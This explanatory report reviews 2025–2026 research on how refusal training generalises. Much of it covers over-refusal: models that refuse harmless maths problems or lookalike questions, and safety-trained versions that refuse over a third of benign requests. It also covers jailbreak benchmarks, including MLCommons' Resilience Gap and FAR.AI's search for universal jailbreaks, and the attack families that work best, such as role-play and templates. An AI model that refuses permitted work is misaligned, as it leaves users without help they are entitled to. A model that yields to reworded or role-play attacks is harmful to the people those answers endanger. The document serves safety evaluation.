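Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how this sort of learning happens. A common form of safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. But most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and the model may learn to refuse requests that contain them. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained. For example, a request about stealing documents became a question about how to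 get documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. They call what remains refusal triggers.

Before safety training, a small open model based on Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the researchers gave refusals a fifth of the weight in training and helpful answers to harmless requests the rest, it refused 71%. Another small model, trained with a variant of the method, refused 95% after training on refusals alone and 67% after training on the mix.

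Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the triggers to resemble the original requests less and less. With the mixed training, the Llama 3 model's refusals fell from 71% to 45% by the last rewrite. All these requests were harmless, so the fall was an improvement, but it also shows that the model's refusals depended on how closely a request resembled its training examples. Some of the fall may come from a change of content, because the last rewrites dropped details such as the filing cabinet. If resemblance matters in the same way for harmful requests, the model could answer one that is worded in an unfamiliar way. The experiment did not vary harmful requests like this, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly.

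To fix this, they trained the model on helpful answers to the triggers themselves. After training on about 22,000 general examples, the Llama 3 model had refused 96% of the school maths problems in one test set. With 248 examples built from the triggers instead, it refused 1%. But it still refused 56% of the requests in one set of harmless questions, and on three sets of harmful requests, the share it failed to refuse rose from between 0% and 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. No company would release a chatbot that refuses nearly all maths problems, so the experiment is more useful for demonstrating the mechanism than for estimating exact rates in commercial models.

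The wording of the refusals matters as well as that of the requests. In many training sets, a refusal is a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained open models on the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses. They then asked the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon.

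| Training responses (Llama 3.1 8B) | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% |
| Fixed "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason that names the particular danger | 80% |

In all five cases, the model complied with at most 6% of plain harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. The result for "Thank you for asking!" suggests that any fixed opening does some damage, even one unrelated to refusing.

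In another experiment, they used the stock phrase only for training requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for instance), down from 44 when no response had the phrase. It answered about as many questions with "drug", "kill" and "steal" as before. But it answered fewer questions about money, and the drop was the same with every other keyword, so the effect isn't always confined to the chosen word.

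*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarises reports from before 2025 that safety-trained models rejected harmless questions, and that attacks succeeded by putting harmful requests into unusual formats. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Removing it stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. Later researchers argued that several directions are involved.

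Zong and colleagues looked in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for the source of its refusals. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a version of the same model without safety training. After they copied the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, the model refused 61 of 100 harmful requests and 33 of 100 harmless ones. When they instead copied the attention weights, which carry information between tokens, it refused 8 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones. The researchers had kept only requests on which the two original models behaved differently, so 33% doesn't measure how often the model would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. But copying the feed-forward weights brought over both the refusals that the developer wanted and many that it didn't. The two kinds of refusal can be partly separated, since copying one group of four layers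 brought 13 refusals of harmful requests and only one of a harmless request.

A model that has partly learned to refuse particular wording may therefore refuse harmless questions that use it and answer harmful ones that don't. A developer that simply trains the model to refuse more often will probably get fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless questions.

### Aims that the model has to infer

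Users don't always state their aims. A customer might give the bank's assistant a long file about her finances that makes it obvious she wants a fund recommendation, without ever asking for one. To refuse, the assistant has to infer what she wants and then apply the rule to that inference.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. They either stated each request's aim outright or left the model to infer it from incomplete information. The share of unsafe responses averaged 0% for stated aims and between 40% and 48% for inferred ones, depending on how much the model had to infer. The judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim, so partial help counted as safe.

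Difficulty in working out the user's aim can't account for the gap. The researchers built harmless aims in the same way and tested whether the models could infer them. In the longest texts, one open model, GPT-oss-20b, correctly inferred every harmless aim that required the most reasoning, but 60% of its responses to the harmful counterparts were unsafe. The model could usually draw the inference, but did not reliably apply its safety training to the result.

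Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-training methods designed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two safety-trained versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1.

| Model | Unsafe responses, stated aim | Unsafe responses, inferred aim | Over-refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
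| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both methods eliminated unsafe responses when the harmful aim was stated, but helped less when it had to be inferred. The STAR-1 version still responded unsafely in almost half of the inferred cases. Both versions also refused more than a third of a set of harmless requests, nearly all of which the original model had answered. A model card that reported only the results for stated aims would give both versions a perfect score. These are two versions of one small model, and a large developer may well manage a better trade-off. But we would expect this pattern if the training had taught the model to be wary of certain words and topics more than to recognise harmful aims.

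### Would training on the rules themselves help?

These results may not hold for models trained with newer methods. Most of the small models in these experiments learned from a few hundred or a few thousand refusals, whereas developers can now train a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. A model that works out what a request is for and which rule applies should depend less on familiar wording. Developers can also train a model to give whatever help is safe instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. The limit then applies to the content of the answer, which disguising the request doesn't change. The bank's assistant could respond to all four forms of the customer's request by explaining how the funds differ and what they cost, without choosing one.

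Several results support the reply. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, models that reason before answering usually followed the specification better than faster models from about the same time. For example, GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89% of prompts and GPT-5 Instant on 82%. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning made another open model, GPT-oss-120b, safer when a harmful aim had to be inferred. In the longest texts, its share of safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. They also read the reasoning of a smaller model from the same family and found that it inferred the aim without recognising it as harmful in 73% of cases at low effort, but in only 13% at high effort. Kim and Kim's results also support the reply, because the models that learned specific reasons were the best at telling harmless questions from harmful ones.

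Each of these results has a weakness as evidence about reworded requests. Guo and Wolfe's prompts were not adversarial, and their grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the top-scoring model. Reasoning gave less of an advantage in the later releases, with GPT-5.4 Thinking scoring 87% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. In Fu and colleagues' test, 37% of responses in the longest texts were still unsafe at high effort, and the extra reasoning takes more time and costs more money. At high effort, the smaller model recognised the harm, gave a warning and helped anyway in 10% of its responses.

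Kim and Kim also tested adversarial requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 25% of them after training on stock phrases alone, 21% after training on phrases with reasons, and 20% after training on reasons alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 27%, 16% and 15%. Adding reasons to the stock phrases made both models somewhat more resistant. Dropping the phrases, which had helped so much with harmless questions, made almost no further difference. Learning to answer harmless questions that look dangerous is apparently a different skill from spotting disguised dangerous ones.

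GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rates on jailbreaks are more encouraging, but OpenAI had also trained it on such attacks, so the rates don't show how much reasoning about policy contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without policy reasoning and give both versions the same requests in plain and reworded forms. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

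Reasoning also can't supply what the policy leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' three judges, all capable models, had the full text of OpenAI's specification and reasoned about it, but still disagreed on at least a fifth of the answers. o3, a reasoning model, was also more prone than the others to refuse sensitive requests outright. Guo and Wolfe's grader did better when it had a short note for each prompt saying what compliance meant there, although in theory the specification should have been enough. Training a model to reason more about a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will interpret the rule as its developer intended.

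Training a model to give safe partial help leaves a similar gap, because someone has to decide what counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues describe a user in danger who asked how to build tools for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer, so a developer that trained only for compliance with the text would have no reason to prefer the answers that suggested alternatives.

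The bank's own rule has the same problem. If the bank tells the assistant not to give personal investment advice, a model that reasons carefully will probably apply the rule to a question about the customer's sister, but it may reasonably treat a short story about a fictional adviser as outside the rule. If the bank wants the assistant to leave the fund out of the story, its instructions need to cover fiction, and its staff need to test the assistant with stories.

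## How much do refusals weaken when requests are reworded?

Testers can isolate the effect of wording with a paired design. They give the same system a harmful request, first in plain form and then reworded, and judge both responses by the same rules. If the system refuses the first version but helps with the second, the subject of the request can't be the reason, because it is the same in both.

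The bank could test its assistant this way by rewording 100 plain requests for personal investment advice as requests for short stories. Any overall difference between the two sets of results would come from the wording, apart from chance variation in the replies and mistakes by the judge.

MLCommons, an association that develops standard tests for AI systems, has built a jailbreak benchmark that uses this design. It published a draft, v0.5, in October 2025 and the first full version, v1.0, a year later.

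### The Resilience Gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate on the same requests reworded

Suppose one of the bank's candidate models responds safely to 97 of the 100 plain requests and 85 of the reworded ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. A second candidate responds safely to 70 and 68, a gap of only 2 points. The second model is still the worse choice, because it gives advice in response to 32 of the reworded requests, compared with 15 for the first. The gap measures how much protection rewording removes, so a deployer also has to look at the two rates to see how much is left.

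The gap is also a net figure. If rewording 100 requests turns 20 safe responses into unsafe ones and 15 unsafe responses into safe ones, the gap is 5 points, although 35 results have changed. A model's refusals can therefore depend heavily on wording even when the gap is zero.

### The 2025 results: 39 systems

For v0.5, Goel and colleagues took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, covering 12 categories of harm, from violent crimes to specialised advice. A program rewrote the requests using publicly known jailbreak tactics. An AI judge then labelled every response as safe or unsafe. They also gave the judge the original plain request to help it interpret the disguised one.

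MLCommons tested 39 text systems without naming them. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model. Every system was less safe under jailbreak attacks than on plain requests. On average, the safe-response rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so the unsafe-response rate about doubled. MLCommons grades systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade for resisting jailbreaks than for safety on plain requests. Six of those 35 dropped two grades.

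On average, the two strongest tactics lowered safe-response rates a lot, while the weakest barely lowered them. All but one of the tactics lowered the rate by more than 30 points for at least one system, but all but one also raised it for at least one system.

The gap gives each tactic equal weight, so it depends on which tactics the testers include. Adding several weak ones would shrink the gap without making any system harder to attack. Someone who knows which tactic works best on a particular system will also succeed more often than the average across tactics.

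### The 2026 results: eight named models

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested fewer systems but named them. The researchers ranked open-weight chat models by recent downloads and took at most one from each company in each of two size classes. They selected ten models but lost two when the hosting service changed what it offered. They completed testing on three smaller models (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7).

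To choose the plain requests, they first put about 12,000 AILuminate requests to 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could produce harmful content. For each hazard, they ranked the remaining requests by the number of safe responses and shortlisted the top 75. Two people then picked 24 from each shortlist that were short, clear and easy to reword, giving 264 requests across 11 hazards.

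The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The researchers tried each attack in various configurations on about 15 other requests and kept the configurations that succeeded most often, so the results concern known attacks in some of their stronger forms. But each attack was a single message, so the attacker could not try something else after a refusal. The results include 11 of the 12 attacks because the judge could not properly assess responses to the other one. MLCommons keeps the reworded prompts private, partly so that developers can't train their models on them.

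The judge, a group of AI models, scored most responses on two scales from 0 to 2. One measured how far the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measured how much the response would help someone carry out that behaviour. A score of 2 on either scale made the response unsafe, so a response that condemned a crime but gave usable instructions for committing it would be unsafe. The judge used only the second scale for privacy and sexual content.

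Across the eight models, the unsafe-response rate rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on reworded ones. The judge makes frequent mistakes, so these figures are not accurate to two decimal places.

The gap was 19.8 points the year before, but Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the two releases used different systems, requests, attacks and judges. The selection of requests alone could have made a large difference to the gap. In v1.0 the researchers favoured requests that most of their 12 screening systems had handled safely, whereas Goel and colleagues describe no such screening.

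The results for individual hazards also suggest that the two releases measured different things. Hate had the lowest unsafe-response rate of the 12 hazards on plain requests in 2025 but was tied for the second highest in 2026. Violent crimes went from the third highest rate to the lowest. Models may have changed somewhat, but a different choice of requests and systems more likely explains the reversal.

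### Do plain refusals predict reworded ones?

If tests with plain requests predicted responses to reworded ones well, the hazards with the lowest unsafe-response rates on plain requests would also have the lowest rates on reworded ones. Maple and colleagues' results for each hazard, averaged over the eight models, allow a rough check.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, reworded (%) | Resilience Gap (points) |
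|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
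| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

The eight models responded unsafely to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crimes, or three of 192 responses (24 requests to each model). After rewording, the rate was one in six. A deployer who saw only the plain results would have thought an unsafe response about 11 times as likely for hate as for violent crimes, but on reworded requests it was only 1.3 times as likely.

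The plain and reworded rates in MLCommons's table have a correlation of about 0.5, calculated here because MLCommons doesn't report one. Differences in the plain rates account for about a quarter of the variation in the reworded rates. On average, a hazard whose plain rate was 10 points higher than another's had a reworded rate only about 2 points higher.

A deployer who knew the overall results in advance would have forecast the reworded rates better by ignoring the differences between hazards on plain requests. Adding the overall gap of 7.57 points to each hazard's plain rate would have given forecasts that missed the true reworded rates by an average of 4.4 points. Guessing the overall reworded rate of 18.65% for every hazard would have missed by an average of 2.2 points. These are also calculations from the table, not MLCommons' own.

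This is a weak test because it has only 11 data points, and leaving out sexual content raises the correlation to about 0.65. The researchers also screened requests partly by how earlier systems had responded to them, which complicates the result. The rates are averages over eight models, while a deployer usually wants to know about one. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard, so outsiders can't check whether refusals of plainly worded requests are a better guide for any particular model.

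The same calculation on the 2025 results gives a much higher correlation, about 0.86 across 12 hazards. In that release, the plain rates were a fairly good guide to which hazards would have the most unsafe responses under attack, but a poor guide to how many there would be. For example, the unsafe-response rate for intellectual property was 12% on plain requests and 34% on reworded ones. A deployer might therefore use a plain test to find a model's weaker subjects, but neither release supports predicting a low reworded rate from a low plain rate.

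Maple and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern by arguing that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that models refuse most often when asked plainly. They add that a hazard has less room to get worse if plain requests already draw many unsafe responses. This second point can't explain much, because even for sexual content about 80% of responses to plain requests were safe, which left plenty of room to get worse.

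The hazard closest to the bank's problem is specialised advice, which covers financial, legal, medical and electoral questions. In 2025 the unsafe-response rate for this hazard rose from 15% to 35%. MLCommons left it out of v1.0 because the current standard lets a model answer such questions fully if it says that it isn't a professional and may make mistakes. Someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring such warnings, so the researchers saw little point in testing whether a jailbreak could remove them. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving the recommendation that the bank forbids, as long as it added a disclaimer.

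### Models that were safer under attack

The overall gap of 7.57 points averages over a large difference between the smaller and larger models. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. A deployer who chose a small model to save money would greatly underestimate its gap by relying on the overall figure.

Size may not explain the difference. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to settle the matter, and one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was at a disadvantage. They found after the test that a version of it had helped generate the prompts for one attack, and they had also used the model when choosing the attack configurations. Its gap may therefore be overstated. They calculate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade, but this doesn't correct for the choice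 of configurations.

Among the larger models, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, which means they gave unsafe responses less often when an attacker had reworded the request. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say that their results can't distinguish among them:

- The model may not have understood the reworded request, and so gave a harmless but useless reply.
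- The judge may have failed to decode a disguised response and labelled it safe.
- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused for that reason.
- The model may really be robust, so that it can identify a harmful aim in an unfamiliar form.

These explanations have different consequences for a deployer. A model that is safe because it can't follow a complicated request may become less safe when its developer makes it better at following instructions. If the judge made the mistake, the model may not have been safe at all. A model that has learned to recognise jailbreaks protects against familiar ones, but it may also refuse harmless requests that look similar. On the bank's website, it might refuse to write any short story about money, including the novelist's.

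Putting harmless requests into the same forms as the jailbreaks would help show whether a model refuses because of the form or because of the harmful request inside it. A model that refused the harmless requests too would be reacting to the form. The case for real robustness would be much stronger if the model answered them well and still refused the harmful versions. MLCommons says it may test for these two kinds of refusal separately.

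### Reframing works better than respelling

Maple and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they work. Attacks that put the request inside a role-play or a ready-made template were the most successful, drawing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time. Attacks that put the request inside a structured format came next, at 32.8%. The rates were much lower, between 12.0% and 14.9%, for attacks that altered the text through encodings, unusual characters or small changes, and for attacks that simply told the model to disregard its rules.

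The rate on plain requests was 11.08%, so this last set of attacks added at most about four percentage points, while role-play and templates more than tripled it. The researchers suggest that reframing works better because it gives the model an apparently legitimate reason to answer, or a format for the answer. This fits the earlier argument that rewording can move a request from a clear rule to a less clear one, while misspelling leaves it under the same rule.

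The researchers spread 11 attacks over seven groups, so some of these results rest on very few attacks. A different role-play might have done much worse. The low rates for encoded text may also have little to do with refusal. A model that can't decode a message will respond harmlessly, but a more capable one can read it and may comply unless its safety training covers that form. Encoded requests may therefore work better against future models.

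### Rewording without an attack

Most of the bank's customers will word their requests differently from the people who wrote the test, even though they won't be trying to jailbreak its assistant. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a harmful request is reworded in fairly ordinary ways.

The researchers took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and prepared four other versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The last comes closest to a jailbreak, but they did not search for versions that would get past a refusal. They wrote all the versions in advance so that the five models received identical texts, and they used another company's model to judge the responses. The judge agreed closely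 with a human on a sample of 185 responses.

Paraphrasing barely changed the average unsafe-response rate across the five models, which was 12.4% for the original requests and 11.1% for the paraphrases (averages calculated from the published table). None of the four kinds of rewording consistently raised the rate. Comparing each model's responses to the original requests with its responses to each kind of rewording gives 20 comparisons. Six showed a statistically significant change, and in five of those the rate fell.

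The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the Chinese translations, where the unsafe-response rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5%. Translation turned 24 safe responses into unsafe ones and two unsafe responses into safe ones. If the bank has tested its assistant only in English, its results may not hold for the customer who writes in Polish, although the study doesn't show how Polish compares with Chinese.

The averages don't show many of the changes in how models responded to individual requests. For each model, the researchers counted the requests that received an unsafe response in at least one of the five versions.

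| Model | Unsafe, original wording (%) | Unsafe, worst single wording (%) | Unsafe in at least one of five wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

None of the rewordings raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall unsafe-response rate, and three of them roughly halved it, so a Resilience Gap calculated from these results would be negative. Yet 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording, compared with between 5% and 9% for the other models.

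A count over five versions can never be lower than a count over one of them, so Zhou and colleagues had to rule out chance. They sent each original request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. The text of the replies often changed, but the judge's verdict stayed the same for all 370 requests. For these two models, the new unsafe responses therefore came from the rewording. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

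The judge rated more than 90% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as preserving the harmful aim, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Indirect questions may therefore seem safer partly because some of them had become less harmful. Excluding the rewordings that had lost the harmful aim reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

On average, testing one wording found 53% of the requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three found 85%. These percentages apply only to these five wordings. Other rewordings would probably have exposed more failures, and three of the four kinds of rewording used the same translation software, so they were less varied than they could have been.

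Rewording also affected responses to harmless requests. The researchers applied the same method to 250 harmless questions, many of which resemble harmful ones. For between 6% and 18% of the questions, depending on the model, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one other. Ordinary rewording therefore changed refusals in both directions, rather than only making models less safe.

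Comparing this with MLCommons' results suggests that accidental rewording mostly changes which requests get an unsafe response, while deliberate attacks can also increase the total number of unsafe responses. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models, requests and judges. To measure how many more unsafe responses deliberate attacks cause than accidental rewording does, a tester would have to give the same models the same requests in plain, paraphrased and adversarial forms.

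### Requests near the boundary

Zhou and colleagues tested older models on clearly harmful requests. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They wrote 115 such requests with the help of AI models and prepared four paraphrases of each that kept the ambiguity.

On average, a model responded safely to all five wordings in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, it responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others. Such mixed results are less surprising for ambiguous requests, where a safe answer may differ only slightly from an unsafe one. Some of the variation may also be random, because the researchers ran many of the models at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same request.

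The paraphrases changed how helpful the models' responses were as well as whether they were safe. The researchers scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe responses zero. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the best and worst scores across the five wordings averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 among safe responses. Most of the variation therefore came from some wordings getting safe responses and others getting unsafe ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.32 overall and 0.23 among safe responses, so even its safe responses varied considerably in helpfulness.

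Answering in more general terms didn't reliably make responses safer. When models discussed the original topic in general terms, the judge rated 58% of the responses unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the rate was 19%. The bank's assistant could have the same problem. If the customer asks which fund to buy and the assistant describes in general terms how someone in her position would choose, the description may fit only one of the bank's funds. Offering to compare the fees on all the bank's funds would be safer, and the bank could test whether the assistant still offers this when customers phrase the question differently.

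## Do developers' own figures agree with outside tests?

When developers report how well their models resist jailbreaks, they have usually chosen the requests, the attacks and the judge themselves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, complained in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such comparisons can show whether a developer has made progress, but not how its model compares with a competitor's.

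Outsiders have now tested many of the same models. Their figures often differ widely from the developers', but the two rarely measure the same thing. One figure may be an average over thousands of attempts, and the other a count of attacks that work nearly every time.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models from four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The requests covered five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

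The researchers called an attack "universal" if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one area (75%). To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, again requiring success on at least half, and ran the full set of 72 only for attacks that passed both rounds.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
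|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

In total, 448 attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 249 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The model, the requests and the judge were the same, so the difference came from the choice of attacks. Two developers could therefore test the same model honestly and publish very different figures if one used random attacks and the other used an expert's.

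The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently instead of finding new ones. Across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model, random and guided attack success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that universal attacks of the kind tested are rare. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks drawn the same way would be. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, such as adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to search for something that works. Timm and colleagues left those out because running them on this scale would have cost too much. An attack that worked on 60% of requests would also not have counted as universal.

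The judge probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of the failed attempts. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results show that safeguards failed but not how much an attacker would have gained.

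The dollar figures are the least certain part. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they vary with the method of calculation. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24. Timm and colleagues also give a fuller estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that one works. The order of the models was the same with every method they used.

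### How a low average can hide a universal jailbreak

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, the same week in which FAR.AI tested the model. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should refuse "under attack", and describes the model as robust. The attacks included newly observed techniques, both in single messages and in longer conversations. xAI doesn't say how many attacks or requests it used, or how well each attack did.

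xAI's figure and FAR.AI's don't measure the same thing. xAI reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, whereas FAR.AI counts the attacks that succeeded on most requests. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose the developer of the bank's model tries 200 rewordings on each of 100 requests for personal investment advice, or 20,000 attempts. One rewording works on 80 of the 100 requests, and the other 199 combined succeed only 66 times. The model has complied in 146 of the 20,000 attempts, or 0.73%. The developer can truthfully publish that figure, but a customer who finds the one effective rewording on a forum will get a recommendation 80% of the time.

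So the two results for Grok 4.5 don't contradict each other. But if xAI tried every attack on the same requests, at most about 1% of the attacks can have worked on three-quarters of those requests, because any more would have pushed the average success rate above 0.73%.

FAR.AI's published counts can be converted into minimum averages for comparison. A universal attack worked on at least 54 of the 360 requests across the five areas, or 15%, even if it failed on all the others. If FAR.AI had run every attack on every request, the random attacks would have averaged at least 0.9% and the expert's attacks at least 11.6%. The true averages are probably higher. The minimum for the random attacks is close to xAI's figure, but the minimum for the expert's attacks is about 16 times xAI's figure.

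Different attacks may explain much of this gap. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks because they expected developers to have patched the well-known versions. xAI writes that it handles remaining failures by monitoring and patching. If a developer patches the failures it finds and then retests with the same attacks, its figure will improve more than the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. xAI doesn't say whether it did this. Its requests may also have covered a wider range of harms than FAR.AI's, and its judge may have been stricter about what counts as compliance.

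xAI's earlier *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) offers weak evidence that familiar attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The model answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning switched on and 5% with it off, but only 2% and 0% when xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message. As with some of the larger models in MLCommons' test, Grok may have recognised the jailbreak and refused for that reason.

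The same comparison could give a different result today. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which sent its full report to the companies before publication, giving them a chance to fix what it had found.

### Where the card and the outsiders agree

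xAI and FAR.AI agree about plain requests. xAI reports that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, refused 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries. Timm and colleagues sent their own requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and in chemistry and explosives the models gave harmful help with hardly any of them. The two tests used different requests but measured nearly the same thing. A deployer could reasonably have trusted the card on how Grok 4.5 responds to plain chemistry requests, although FAR.AI's attacks in the same area often succeeded.

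The developer's figures and the outside tests also partly agree on biology. xAI reports a refusal rate of 97.9% for dangerous biology queries and describes special filters for biological and chemical weapons. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but neither set of attacks included any that were universal in biology against Grok 4.5, which suggests a real improvement. In the other four areas, FAR.AI found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more.

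The judge missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreaks in biology, so it may have exaggerated the improvement there. It must have missed a smaller share for the strongest attacks, because some reached the 75% needed to count against Grok 4.3. If the judge had missed a third of their successes, even an attack that always worked would have scored only 67%. Its misses could still have kept a few attacks against Grok 4.5 below 75%.

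By FAR.AI's fuller estimate, chemistry was the cheapest area in which to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, at $102. The card gives no sign that chemistry was weaker. The refusal rates for the two subjects differ by only 1.2 percentage points, and xAI describes the same kinds of filter for both.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside result looks better than OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported that Sol refused only 59% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while FAR.AI found no universal attack against it in cybersecurity or any other area. Again, the tests measured different things. OpenAI tested the model without its filters, whereas FAR.AI tested the service that OpenAI sells to developers, where companies usually add protections beyond the model's own training. Both results can be correct, because such protections can block attacks that the model alone would not refuse.

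The results for Sol are therefore compatible. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in the model, and the protections around it stopped FAR.AI's attacks from working reliably. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which it tested two weeks earlier, so the good results for OpenAI and Anthropic weren't confined to one release.

### Conversations instead of single messages

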